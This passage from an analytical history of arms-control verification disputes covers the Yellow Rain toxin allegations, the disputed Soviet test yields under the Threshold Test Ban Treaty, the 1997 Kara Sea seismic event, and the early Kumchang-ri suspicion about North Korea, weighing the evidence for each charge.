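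Either the universities had received very different samples or they had made mistakes, because chance cannot explain the difference. If the poison had been equally common in all the samples and the laboratories equally accurate, the odds against all five positives falling among the universities' six samples, and none among a hundred others, would have been about 17 million to one. Three laboratories tested portions of one sample, a yellow powder from Laos. Minnesota had reported that it contained 143 parts per million of T-2, the best-known trichothecene, which was the highest level in any sample. The Army and Porton Down found none, though their methods should have detected a few parts per million.

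Watson's agency replied that the toxin had decomposed before the government laboratories tested for it. Meselson and Robinson answer that pure T-2 is stable and that there seems to be no experimental evidence that it breaks down under the conditions in which the Army and Porton stored their samples.

All these laboratories used gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. The chemist vaporizes an extract of the sample and sends it through a long tube, where different substances travel at different speeds. A mass spectrometer then breaks the molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses. The time a substance takes to emerge and the masses of its fragments together identify it. When the substance is present at very low concentrations, though, some of the many other compounds in leaves, powder and blood can be mistaken for it.

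Contamination is a further problem. Some of the blood results were only a few parts per billion, which means a millilitre held roughly a ten-thousandth of the weight of a grain of table salt. In the four years before these tests, Mirocha's laboratory had published more than twenty papers on work with much larger amounts of trichothecenes, including the ones it then reported in the samples. A trace left on a flask or carried over from the previous run could have produced a positive result. The Army and Porton Down laboratories both found they had to use new glassware for every analysis. Chemists also guard against such errors by running blanks, artificial samples known to contain none of the substance, before and after each unknown.

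The blood and urine results have another weakness. According to Ashton and his co-authors, T-2 has a half-life in the blood of only a few hours, yet doctors drew most of the positive samples between one and ten weeks after the alleged attacks. With a half-life of six hours, only about one part in 270 million would remain after a week. Any toxin present must therefore have entered the body shortly before the test, perhaps in mouldy food. Evidence from one dead soldier supports this explanation, because his stomach and intestines contained much more T-2 than his other organs did, along with aflatoxin, another mould poison.

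Control samples from people who had not been attacked should have shown whether positive tests were evidence of an attack, but by 1983 the government had reported only nine controls, all negative. *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, a 2007 reanalysis by Katz and Singer, found positives among 26 of 146 alleged victims, or 18 percent. If people who had not been attacked tested positive at the same rate, nine controls would all test negative about one time in six.

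The two sides also disagree about the later controls. Katz and Singer say that all of them were negative. Meselson and Robinson cite an internal report of April 1987 from the Army's medical intelligence agency, which listed 24 of 146 controls as positive and concluded that the blood and urine samples could not be used as evidence. The matching totals of 146 suggest that one side may have misread the other's group, but neither publication resolves this. If about 16 percent of controls and 18 percent of alleged victims were positive, the tests had no value as evidence of an attack.

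A few of the positive results may have been correct detections of natural toxins. Canadian investigators found trichothecenes in the blood of 5 of 270 people in Thailand, none of whom claimed exposure or had been near an alleged attack. They also found a toxin-producing mould on a leaf from a Thai village where people had reported a yellow shower, and in 1987 British scientists found the toxins in Thai food crops. These findings refute Haig's claim that the toxins did not occur in the region. Still, the many negative samples suggest that they were uncommon, so false positives probably explain more of the Minnesota and Rutgers results than natural mould does.

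In June 1982 the British government told Parliament that it believed chemical weapons, "probably including mycotoxins" (toxins made by moulds), had been used in Southeast Asia. Porton Down then found nothing, but the government did not say so until May 1986. In the meantime some American officials and journalists took the silence as confirmation and claimed that Britain was hiding positive results to protect its relations with Moscow.

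### The yellow material

Even in the four yellow samples that the administration said contained trichothecenes, the toxin made up less than a few hundredths of one percent of the material. For nearly three years American laboratories tested yellow spots and powders without identifying what the rest of the material was. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down put a sample under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was almost entirely pollen. Meselson, a Harvard biologist who became the leading critic of the charge, says in the Future of Life Institute's *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain* (2019) that the scientist was a beekeeper. Laboratories in six other countries confirmed the finding. By 1987 scientists had examined more than 50 yellow samples from alleged attacks, and every one was mainly pollen.

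In November 1982 American officials said that the Soviet Union had added the pollen on purpose. Watson told reporters that the wet spray would poison people through the skin and that, once it dried, wind or movement would raise a toxic dust of just the right size to lodge in the lungs. She called it a "very clever, clever mixture". But the dried samples did not disperse in this way. By the time a reporter asked why every sample contained pollen, officials could fit almost any finding into the theory. John Hawes of the State Department replied that he had no idea how the Soviets made the material, because "We've not been in their factory."

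Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, tested pollen from the spots in early 1983. She found that it came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on one leaf. A factory would have produced a uniform mixture, and a Soviet factory would presumably have used Soviet plants. In April Meselson and a colleague held a workshop for government and university experts. He recalls that the group's best guess was that poisoned bees had vomited on the leaves. The group then consulted Thomas Seeley, a Yale bee specialist, who had a simpler explanation, that the spots were bee droppings.

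The yellow spots resembled bee droppings in several respects. The average spot from an alleged attack in Laos was 3.2 millimetres across, compared with 3.3 for the droppings of one Asian honeybee species. Both contained occasional bee hairs. The pollen grains in the yellow samples were empty husks, because bees digest the protein inside and excrete the shell.

Entomologists did not yet know whether tropical bees defecated together in large enough numbers to look like rain. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and the Thai bee expert Pongthep Akratanakul watched them do it near Chiang Mai. Bees flying too high to be easily seen dropped hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within several minutes. A US government team saw the same thing in April, when its doctor and Hmong interpreter were caught in a shower of droppings. A 1989 study, described in Distillations' *The Mystery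 of Yellow Rain* (2018), suggested that the flights help keep the nest from overheating, which deforms the larvae. The bees lost about a fifth of their weight on these flights, mostly on hot days, and lighter bees give off less heat.

Some villagers in China had made the same mistake in 1976, when yellow showers fell in Jiangsu province. They thought aircraft were dropping poison and refused to eat or drink anything the showers might have touched. Scientists from Nanjing University found no unusual illness, saw pollen under the microscope and concluded that bees were responsible. They published their findings in 1977, but Western investigators did not hear of them until 1983.

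The bee finding also undermined the toxin analyses, because the yellow samples that Minnesota and Rutgers had reported as positive were bee droppings too. In a letter to Scientific American (1986), Seeley, Nowicke, Meselson and Guillemin argued that any trichothecenes must have arrived in some other form. They ruled out a gas, because trichothecenes hardly evaporate, and a fine mist, because it would have hung in dense clouds near the ground, which witnesses had not described. The remaining possibility was an unknown substance that repeatedly fell on villages in lethal amounts without anyone noticing or collecting it.

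Rosen countered that his sample also seemed to contain polyethylene glycol, an industrial chemical that bees do not make, which he thought ruled out a natural origin. But industry makes over 100 million pounds of it and its derivatives a year for many uses, and the powder had passed from a Hmong soldier through an American, ABC News and a private laboratory before it reached Rosen. Chemists analysing the US government's samples did not report finding it.

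### The interviews

In his March 1982 report to Congress, Haig claimed that witnesses described a common set of symptoms that matched trichothecene poisoning. Robinson and colleagues checked the interviews and found that only 2 of the first 60 alleged witnesses had reported that set. By 1984 the count was 5 of 217. This is a demanding test, because victims of a single poison would not all have the same symptoms, but the low counts contradict the report's claim that the accounts agreed. Haig's staff had compared the symptoms with those of six chemical weapons, but not with those of local diseases, smoke inhalation or blast injuries.

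The interview method biased refugees' accounts toward agreement. In the Army's 1979 survey, Hmong interpreters chose only refugees who said they had seen attacks, so the team never met neighbours who might have disagreed. The survey's second question was "Where were you when it happened?" Interviewers did not separate what people had seen from what they had heard from others.

Late in 1983 the State and Defense Departments sent a permanent team to Thailand. The team re-interviewed earlier witnesses and looked for others from the same places. One man had said he saw chemical attacks on a village and six deaths "with his own eyes". When the team pointed out that he had been fighting in distant jungle at the time, he said other people had told him about them. Another described gas attacks when interviewed in a group but denied them when interviewed alone. A resistance leader who had lived for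 eight years on the slopes of Phu Bia, in the area where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened, said he had never experienced an attack or seen evidence of one.

The team also interviewed three families from one village whose houses stood ten metres apart. The families could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. The team explained that the Hmong reckoned time by seasons, but many of the 1979 interviews included exact days. The dates matter because Haig's report claimed that secret intelligence showed military activity at the time and place of every reported lethal attack. The interviewers had probably pressed refugees for dates they did not know, and analysts then checked those dates against the intelligence.

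Between December 1983 and June 1984 the team investigated 36 suspected attacks and found no medical confirmation of any. In November 1985 it told Washington that information about yellow rain in Laos was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. This assessment became public only through requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

### The case that attacks took place

The Hmong who reported attacks had lost relatives, and some reject the bee explanation. In 2012 the American radio programme Radiolab interviewed Eng Yang, who had visited villages where attacks had allegedly happened, with his niece, the writer Kao Kalia Yang, translating. He said the Hmong gathered honey and knew what bee droppings looked like, a remark the programme did not translate on air. One of the hosts dismissed his account as hearsay.

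Hillmer and Yang criticize Radiolab for leaving out scientists who disagreed with Meselson. They describe themselves as agnostic about yellow rain and call for more research. Hillmer discloses that he introduced the programme to the family and regrets it. The article quotes Mirocha defending his laboratory ("I am confident that we found what we said we found") and reports his view that the Hmong must have known about bee showers.

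Most of the Hmong and Thai villagers to whom Meselson's group showed spots of bee droppings did not recognize them, and some Hmong identified them as the poison. Akratanakul, who had worked on bees for years, said he had never noticed the deposits before the controversy. Some Hmong surely knew what bee droppings looked like, but if the Hmong had generally recognized them, many of those who handed them in from 1979 onward would have been lying, which few people on either side believe.

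Katz and Singer make the fullest case that some chemical attacks did occur. They catalogued 766 alleged attacks between 1975 and 1985, using 8,529 pages of declassified documents. They argue that bees cannot explain the reported deaths, or the 69 alleged attacks in Afghanistan, where bee showers are not known to happen. Only 57 percent of the reports that mentioned a gas or powder called it yellow, and about a quarter of all reports involved no aircraft. They also note that some environmental samples with T-2 contained no pollen. This is consistent with the finding that all the yellow material was pollen, because the environmental samples also included leaves and pond water.

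They divided the evidence into twelve blocks, ranked each for reliability, and scored how strongly ten of them supported each of three hypotheses. The scores averaged 7.64 out of 10 for deliberate use, 5.42 for natural causes, and 3 for fabrication or confusion. They concluded that someone had used lethal chemical or toxin weapons, but could not identify the agent or who was responsible. Katz was then a consultant to the State Department's office for biological weapons, though the article states that its views are the authors' own.

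The scores are weaker support than they look. Several blocks of evidence, including the attack data, the Hmong interviews and probably the press reports, rely heavily on the same refugee accounts, so a mistake by the refugees would raise several scores at once. Katz and Singer also decided that the detailed attack data gave no support to natural causes or confusion, although mistaken witnesses would have produced detailed reports too. The scores show how well the evidence fits each explanation, but they are not likelihood ratios.

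The same problem affects Katz and Singer's comparison of refugee reports with intelligence. More than 60 percent of the reports from 1979 to 1982 were consistent with known battles, flight paths and other data, but in a region under constant air attack, many mistaken reports would also have matched. If half of the mistaken reports would have matched, a match is only 1.2 times as likely for a true report as for a mistaken one. They admit that their judgements are subjective and publish them so that others can substitute their own.

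Katz and Singer put more trust in interviews from before 1983, when refugees knew less about the advantages of claiming to be victims. Meselson and Robinson prefer those from after the permanent team arrived, because the team cross-checked them. Refugees probably had more reason to exaggerate later, but cross-checking is the better safeguard, and it exposed errors in the early accounts.

The best direct evidence of deliberate use came from a Lao officer who had defected. He said he had flown missions to fire rockets of poisonous smoke at Hmong villages, and that a commander had warned him to fly higher than usual for his own safety. His account deserves more weight than second-hand reports, but it describes smoke from rockets, not a yellow rain of mould toxin. Meselson says the CIA also questioned hundreds of captured or surrendered Vietnamese soldiers, some from chemical units, and that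 one interrogator later wrote that he doubted the charge.

Meselson and Robinson accept that armies in Laos and Cambodia used tear gas, phosphorus and smoke markers, any of which could have hurt people. Haig's charge that the Soviet Union was supplying trichothecenes as weapons has almost no surviving support. It is harder to rule out that someone used another harmful chemical at some point. The original samples no longer exist, so nobody can retest them.

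### The real Soviet germ weapons programme

The Soviet Union did run a large secret programme to make germ weapons, in violation of the 1972 convention. The first US compliance report, in 1984, accused it in the same passage of running this programme and of involvement in toxin warfare. According to Ford, the reports were still alleging a Russian germ weapons programme in 2005.

Part of the evidence came from the city of Sverdlovsk, where anthrax broke out in April 1979. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. The CIA suspected an airborne leak from a military laboratory, and a working group that included Meselson judged this "probable". The group's main doubt was that people kept dying for six weeks, while textbooks said that inhaled anthrax caused illness within a few days.

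After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city. His wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, asked the families of 68 people who had died where the victims had lived and worked. Their homes were scattered across the south of the city, but their probable daytime locations fell in a narrow strip that ran from the military laboratory to the southern city limit. Weather records showed that the wind had blown steadily along that line on only one day. This pattern fit an airborne release from the laboratory, and tainted meat from black-market sellers would not have produced it. Mirocha has pointed out that Meselson had earlier suggested a natural cause, so Meselson, a critic of the yellow rain charge, had been wrong about another American accusation.

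A state that secretly makes anthrax weapons is more likely than others to supply toxins to its allies, so the Soviet programme raises the prior probability of the yellow rain charge. But it is not direct evidence that aircraft poisoned villages in Laos. An observer who raised his estimate from 10 to 40 percent on learning of the programme would still have to examine the evidence from Southeast Asia. The positive tests could hardly raise his estimate further if alleged victims and controls tested positive at nearly the same rate, and the absence of any recovered munition or medically confirmed victim should lower it. Making germ weapons is also a different act from using mould toxins, and trichothecenes are a poor choice for a state that has anthrax.

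### What followed from the charge

The administration kept the accusation in its compliance reports after its own chemists and field team had failed to confirm it. The 1987 edition still said that the Soviet Union had been involved in the "production, transfer, and use" of trichothecenes. Haig's speech had made it hard to back down, and officials could say that the attacks had stopped before the better investigations began. Meselson said in 2019 that the government had never told him he was right, though a few years earlier it had conceded that it might have been wrong. The reports listed the yellow rain charge alongside the true charge about germ weapons, which gave sceptics a reason to doubt both.

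The charge also helped the case for new American chemical weapons. The United States had stopped making them in 1969, and the Reagan administration wanted to produce binary nerve-gas munitions, in which two less toxic chemicals mix on the way to the target. Congress refused to fund them for several years, then approved the money with conditions in 1985. Production began in December 1987. One of the Radiolab hosts called yellow rain a "pretense" for this decision, which probably overstates its role. The administration also pointed to the Soviet Union's large stock of chemical weapons, which was real, and it would have asked for the new weapons without the yellow rain charge.

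The dispute had a more useful result at the United Nations. In December 1980, under American pressure, the General Assembly passed resolution 35/144, which asked the Secretary-General to investigate the reports with expert help. The experts interviewed refugees but could not enter Laos, Cambodia or Afghanistan, and their final report two years later neither confirmed nor dismissed the charge. States had not agreed how much proof such a finding required, and *Weapons of War or Ravages of Nature?* (1992) noted that they still had not.

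In December 1982 the General Assembly also asked for a permanent procedure for investigating alleged chemical or biological weapons use, which became the Secretary-General's Mechanism. Any member state can request an investigation, and governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance. In 2013 the Secretary-General used it in Syria, where his inspectors confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin but had no mandate to identify who had used it.

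## Suspected illegal nuclear tests: Soviet yields and the Kara Sea event, 1983–1997

While the Reagan administration was defending the yellow rain charge, it also accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons above the legal yield limit. The evidence was much better than the leaves and refugee testimony used to support the yellow rain charge, since seismic stations around the world recorded every large Soviet test. The mistake was in estimating the tests' explosive power from those recordings.

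### The 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limits the yield, or explosive energy, of an underground test to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150.

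Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they were observing it from 1976. Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the treaty allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

In March 1987 the administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine date such accusations from 1981 to 1990. Defense Department witnesses argued that the alleged violations mattered because tests of 300 to 450 kilotons would be useful to Soviet warhead designers. They said most Soviet long-range missile warheads by then had yields of around 500 kilotons.

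### From seismic waves to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth by compressing the rock. Seismologists measure the size of these waves at many distant stations, correct for distance and average the results to get a magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the wave. A formula fitted to explosions of known yield converts the magnitude into a yield in kilotons. The United States knew the yields of its own tests in Nevada and of some French tests in the Sahara, but not those of Soviet tests.

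Nevada tests were a poor guide to the yields of explosions at the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by Congress's technical advisers, explains that the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits them strongly. The same bomb would therefore produce a larger seismic magnitude there than in Nevada.

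Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, taken from earlier seismological work. Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

A lawful Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons has a log Y of 2.176, so the first formula gives a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would calculate log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or about 470 kilotons. The same bomb would have registered only 5.68 in Nevada, so the analyst should first subtract 0.40 from the Soviet magnitude. Seismologists call this adjustment the bias correction. The table shows how the estimated yield of the 150-kiloton test changes if the correction is too small.

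| Amount subtracted from the Soviet magnitude | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 470 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 260 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 170 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 150 kilotons |

These figures show only the size of the effect, because the constants in the US government's own formula were classified. They also apply to hard rock below the water table, and looser, drier rock would weaken the signal.

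### The correction the United States applied

American officials knew of the problem before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island where the deep rock resembles that under the Soviet sites, and the Nevada formula estimated its yield at 300 kilotons. Even so, when the treaty took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields far above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the protest.

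In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed a correction. To be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. By the published formulas, half the proper correction would make a lawful 150-kiloton test look like a 260-kiloton one. The panel's choice was defensible for a warning system, in which a missed violation may be worse than a false alarm. But because the panel deliberately left the estimates high, they were unsuitable as proof of a violation.

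The accusers saw the correction as a way of excusing Soviet cheating. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid challenging Moscow, and that it made tests of about 300 kilotons legal on paper. The Alaskan explosion is good evidence against this, because it showed the same effect at an American site nine years before the treaty was signed.

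Other critics thought the correction was far too small. Their best evidence came from surface waves, which travel along the Earth's crust and mostly bypass the hot rock beneath Nevada. When seismologists compared explosions with equal surface-wave magnitudes, the P-wave magnitudes were 0.3 to 0.4 units lower in Nevada than at the Soviet site. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) wrote that neglecting such differences had led to "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating". The government raised its correction several times as panels of seismologists pressed it to. But David Hafemeister, a physicist who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, considers the value in use that year "much too low".

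### How a measurement became a "likely" violation

Hafemeister recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that six agencies split evenly over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not believe it had, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the Secretary of Defense did. President Reagan broke the tie in favour of the charge. Hafemeister thinks politics drove the decision, because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was calling for a complete ban on testing and the charge eased the pressure on Washington to agree. He was on the losing side of the argument, but the even split is a fact, and the phrase "likely violation" concealed it.

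The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the charge in 1988 and found that the seismic evidence did not support it. With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 came out above 150 kilotons, as did about the same number of American tests measured by the same method. Some such results are unavoidable, because random error will make about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons measure slightly higher. With a correction of 0.35, the six largest tests at the main Soviet site between 1976 and 1986 averaged 153 kilotons, and the largest measured 176. Adding surface-wave data where available lowered the average to 150 and the largest to 161.

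This evidence was strong but not conclusive. The seismologists had chosen 0.35 partly to make the two kinds of wave agree, so anyone who distrusted the surface waves could also distrust the correction.

US officials described their methods as accurate to a "factor of two", meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less fewer than one time in 40. If the errors were independent, two such tests would both measure 150 or less fewer than one time in 1,600, so a government planning a series of illegal tests could not count on avoiding detection.

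Averaging over many tests reduces random error, but it cannot remove a mistaken bias correction, which shifts every yield estimate at a site in the same direction. Statisticians at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory found that Soviet yields were distributed as if the testers were observing a ceiling. This was useful evidence because a state that ignored the treaty would have had no reason to stop at any particular yield. However, the estimate of that ceiling, whether 150 kilotons or higher, still depended on the bias correction.

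The accusers also pointed out that the largest tests at Semipalatinsk had grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed, and inferred that the Soviet Union had first tested up to the limit and then exceeded it. But the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from its Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya, and yields at Semipalatinsk had shown a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty.

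Kenneth Adelman's successor as director of the arms control agency defended the charge on different grounds in June 1988. He said that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". This reasoning is mistaken, because poor measurements are not evidence of cheating when they would be equally poor if the Soviets were complying.

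### The joint experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the expanding shock wave crushes and short-circuits it from the bottom up. The speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The method requires foreign technicians at the test site and advance notice of the explosion, so it cannot detect a secret test.

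The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismology could do equally well if each side first measured a few explosions of known yield at the other's test site. Administration witnesses called its study "flawed" but gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee no technical evidence, even when asked. Van der Vink and Paine, who report this exchange, both had a side in the dispute. Van der Vink had directed the study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. However, the published hearing records the committee chairman's complaint about the missing evidence.

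In 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each government let the other measure one of its tests. CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. Soviet seismologists, using the distant recordings that Washington considered unreliable, estimated 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department announced that the test had complied. The department was probably right, since the two results differ by far less than a factor of 1.3, but it had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt.

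At Semipalatinsk the Americans measured the yield of a Soviet explosion from close by, so they could compare it with the seismic magnitude. The rock under the site had not changed since the 1970s, so a correction based on this explosion also applied to earlier tests in the same area. The comparison supported the larger correction, and Hafemeister credits it with finally persuading the government, although he thinks the geological evidence should have been enough. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling the violations "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit.

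Outsiders could check only part of this. The US government would not release the yield of the Soviet test, or of five earlier ones that Moscow had disclosed, although Moscow had agreed to publication. A Soviet journal published other yields in 1989. For four recent explosions, yields estimated from signals recorded in Norway matched the published figures to within a factor of 1.3. This supports the accuracy of seismology but does not rule out that the Soviet authors understated every yield in the same proportion. The on-site measurement is better evidence because the Americans made it themselves.

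Under the treaty, each side would give the other the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area once both had ratified it. American senators held up ratification partly because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields, and the delay kept the United States from getting data that would have helped it do so. The data would not have ended all suspicion, since the original treaty gave neither side a way to verify the yields that the other declared. The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990, after Presidents Bush and Gorbachev had signed new verification rules.

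Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban used the dispute to stall it. They cite a former Pentagon official who said in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues, because working on it took time away from a ban. The accusation of Soviet cheating probably did make delay easier. But the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed a ban because they wanted to keep testing, and they would have opposed it even if no one had disputed the Soviet yields.

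### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The reports that contained the false charge about yields also correctly accused the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar. The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide missile defences. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The United States called it a violation, and Moscow admitted in 1989 that it was.

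The treaty rule concerned where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it faced, and both were visible from above. Unlike estimates of Soviet test yields, a judgment about whether the radar was on the Soviet border did not depend on a disputed correction.

Some officials nevertheless exaggerated what the violation meant. The Stimson Center's *Crime and Punishment* says they presented the radar and Soviet air defences as parts of a master plan for a nationwide missile defence, which the Soviet Union never built. Hafemeister calls the radar a "clear-cut" violation but says it was not militarily significant for shooting down American missiles. A government could therefore have been right to demand the radar's removal but wrong to see it as a sign that Moscow was about to abandon the treaty.

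Moscow's admission showed that Soviet leaders would break an arms control treaty and deny it for years. But it was not evidence about how well P waves travel under Kazakhstan, which the joint experiment had already addressed directly.

### The Kara Sea event of August 1997

Russia and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. On 16 August 1997 seismic stations recorded a small event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, where Russia kept its remaining test site. Two days later the CIA circulated an interagency committee's secret alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test there. White House officials called a meeting on 20 August, American diplomats complained to the Russian ambassador in Washington and to the Foreign Ministry in Moscow, and at the end of the month the administration said publicly that the event had "explosive characteristics"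 (Smith 1997, *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*).

Analysts had some reason for their suspicion at first. That same week, the Russians were carrying out weapons-related experiments at the Novaya Zemlya test site, not far from the tremor. The Russian government said these were subcritical, meaning they set off no self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and the treaty permits such experiments. Earthquakes in the area were also rare. Ringdal (1997), a seismologist in Norway, noted that scientists had confirmed only one before, in 1986.

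But the tremor occurred under the Kara Sea, and Ringdal put it at least 100 kilometres from the test site. A prototype of the treaty's international data centre, in Virginia, had located it automatically about an hour after it happened, and the centre's experts confirmed the location within days. The sea there is about 400 metres deep, and a nuclear test under it would have required a large drilling operation that nobody had seen.

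Richards and Kim (1997), seismologists at Columbia University, set out the other evidence in *Nature* that October. The nearest station in the treaty's network, in northern Norway, was out of operation that day, so they used a research station in Finland outside the network. P waves travel faster than shear waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. At the Finnish station, the gap was about eight seconds longer than for an earlier nuclear explosion at the test site, so the event must have happened roughly 80 kilometres farther from the station.

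The shape of the signal also pointed to an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward evenly and produces mainly P waves, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong shear waves. The August event had weak P waves relative to its shear waves. A small aftershock followed about four hours later. Aftershocks are common after earthquakes, but seismologists would not expect to detect one after a small nuclear explosion.

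Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said as early as 28 August that the event was an ordinary earthquake in the Kara Sea, about 60 miles from Novaya Zemlya, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997) records. Any seismologist with the data could check the location he gave.

The American government took longer than outside scientists to accept that the event was not a nuclear test. By mid-September a classified Air Force study had also concluded that it was most likely a small offshore earthquake, according to Nilsen (1997), writing for the environmental group Bellona. The CIA did not withdraw the suspicion until 4 November, after its director, George Tenet, had asked four outside experts to review the case. They judged that the tremor was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the work at the test site. Some officials and scientists told Smith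 that the delay came partly from distrust of Russian activity near the site and partly from reluctance to admit a mistake.

The panel would not say whether the event was an earthquake or a conventional explosion. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* criticized this as an evasion that made the monitoring system look weaker than it was. Some doubt remained because Ringdal could not determine the event's depth, and a great depth would have ruled out an explosion. But the location, seismic waves and aftershock together made an earthquake far more likely than a conventional explosion beneath the sea floor.

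President Clinton sent the test ban to the Senate on 23 September, while his officials were still calling the event unresolved. Opponents cited the confusion as proof that nobody could verify the treaty. Richards and Kim disagreed, arguing that if stations could locate and identify an event of magnitude 3.5 without the nearest instrument, they could monitor the Russian site down to magnitude 3 or lower. That corresponds to about a twentieth of a kiloton for an ordinary underground explosion, or a few kilotons with decoupling, in which the tester explodes the device in a large cavity to muffle the signal.

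The treaty's critics still had a valid concern about smaller tests. The outside panel said the episode showed how hard it is to identify tests with very low yields, and the same difficulty lies behind the later American charge that China tested a device in 2020. But this difficulty would have existed without the earthquake, which was unrelated to Russian activity at the test site. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, and a prompt correction in 1997 would probably not have changed the result, because many senators also doubted that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing them.

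## North Korea, 1998–2002: one suspicion checked by a visit, one that ended an agreement

Seismologists could use recordings made in Finland to clear Russia of the Kara Sea charge. American officials had no comparable tool for North Korea, where they first suspected a reactor inside a mountain and later a uranium plant at an unknown location.

Both suspicions concerned the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze a small working reactor at its Yongbyon nuclear centre and two larger ones under construction, all of a type well suited to making plutonium for bombs. It also stopped extracting plutonium, left 8,000 spent fuel rods in storage and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return, an international consortium would build two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for bombs, by a target date of 2003, and supply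 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was finished. Washington also promised to move toward normal relations. The agreement put off the IAEA's questions about North Korea's past plutonium production, according to *IAEA's Activities in North Korea*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

American satellites photographed tunnels and pipelines under construction near the village of Kumchang-ri, north-west of Yongbyon, in 1989. Suspicion grew when analysts learned that the military crew that had built Yongbyon was working there, according to *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, a profile by the American non-proliferation group NTI. Judging by the excavated soil, some thought the site could hold a reactor or a reprocessing plant, with dams and pipes as a cooling system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* cites South Korean reports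 that put the excavation at 400,000 cubic metres, enough for a 200-megawatt reactor.

On 17 August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies believed the site was the centre of an effort to revive the frozen weapons programme. The headline called it an "A-bomb plant". But a senior official quoted in the article said North Korea had not yet broken the agreement, because there was no evidence that it had begun pouring cement for a reactor or reprocessing plant, according to the summary in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998*. The Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* reported that other officials disagreed about whether the digging itself was a violation.

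A week later the trade journal *NuclearFuel* reported that officials had no hard information linking the tunnels to any nuclear facility. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August, 1998*, the journal also reported that experts at the Defense Intelligence Agency had cautiously concluded that the tunnels might have an unrelated industrial or military purpose. Quinones (1998), who had handled North Korea at the State Department, pointed out in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that the country digs for many reasons. A military crew and a huge excavation would be almost as likely at a hidden arms factory as at a hidden reactor, so they were weak evidence of a nuclear purpose. The dams and pipes were somewhat better evidence, though factories also need water.

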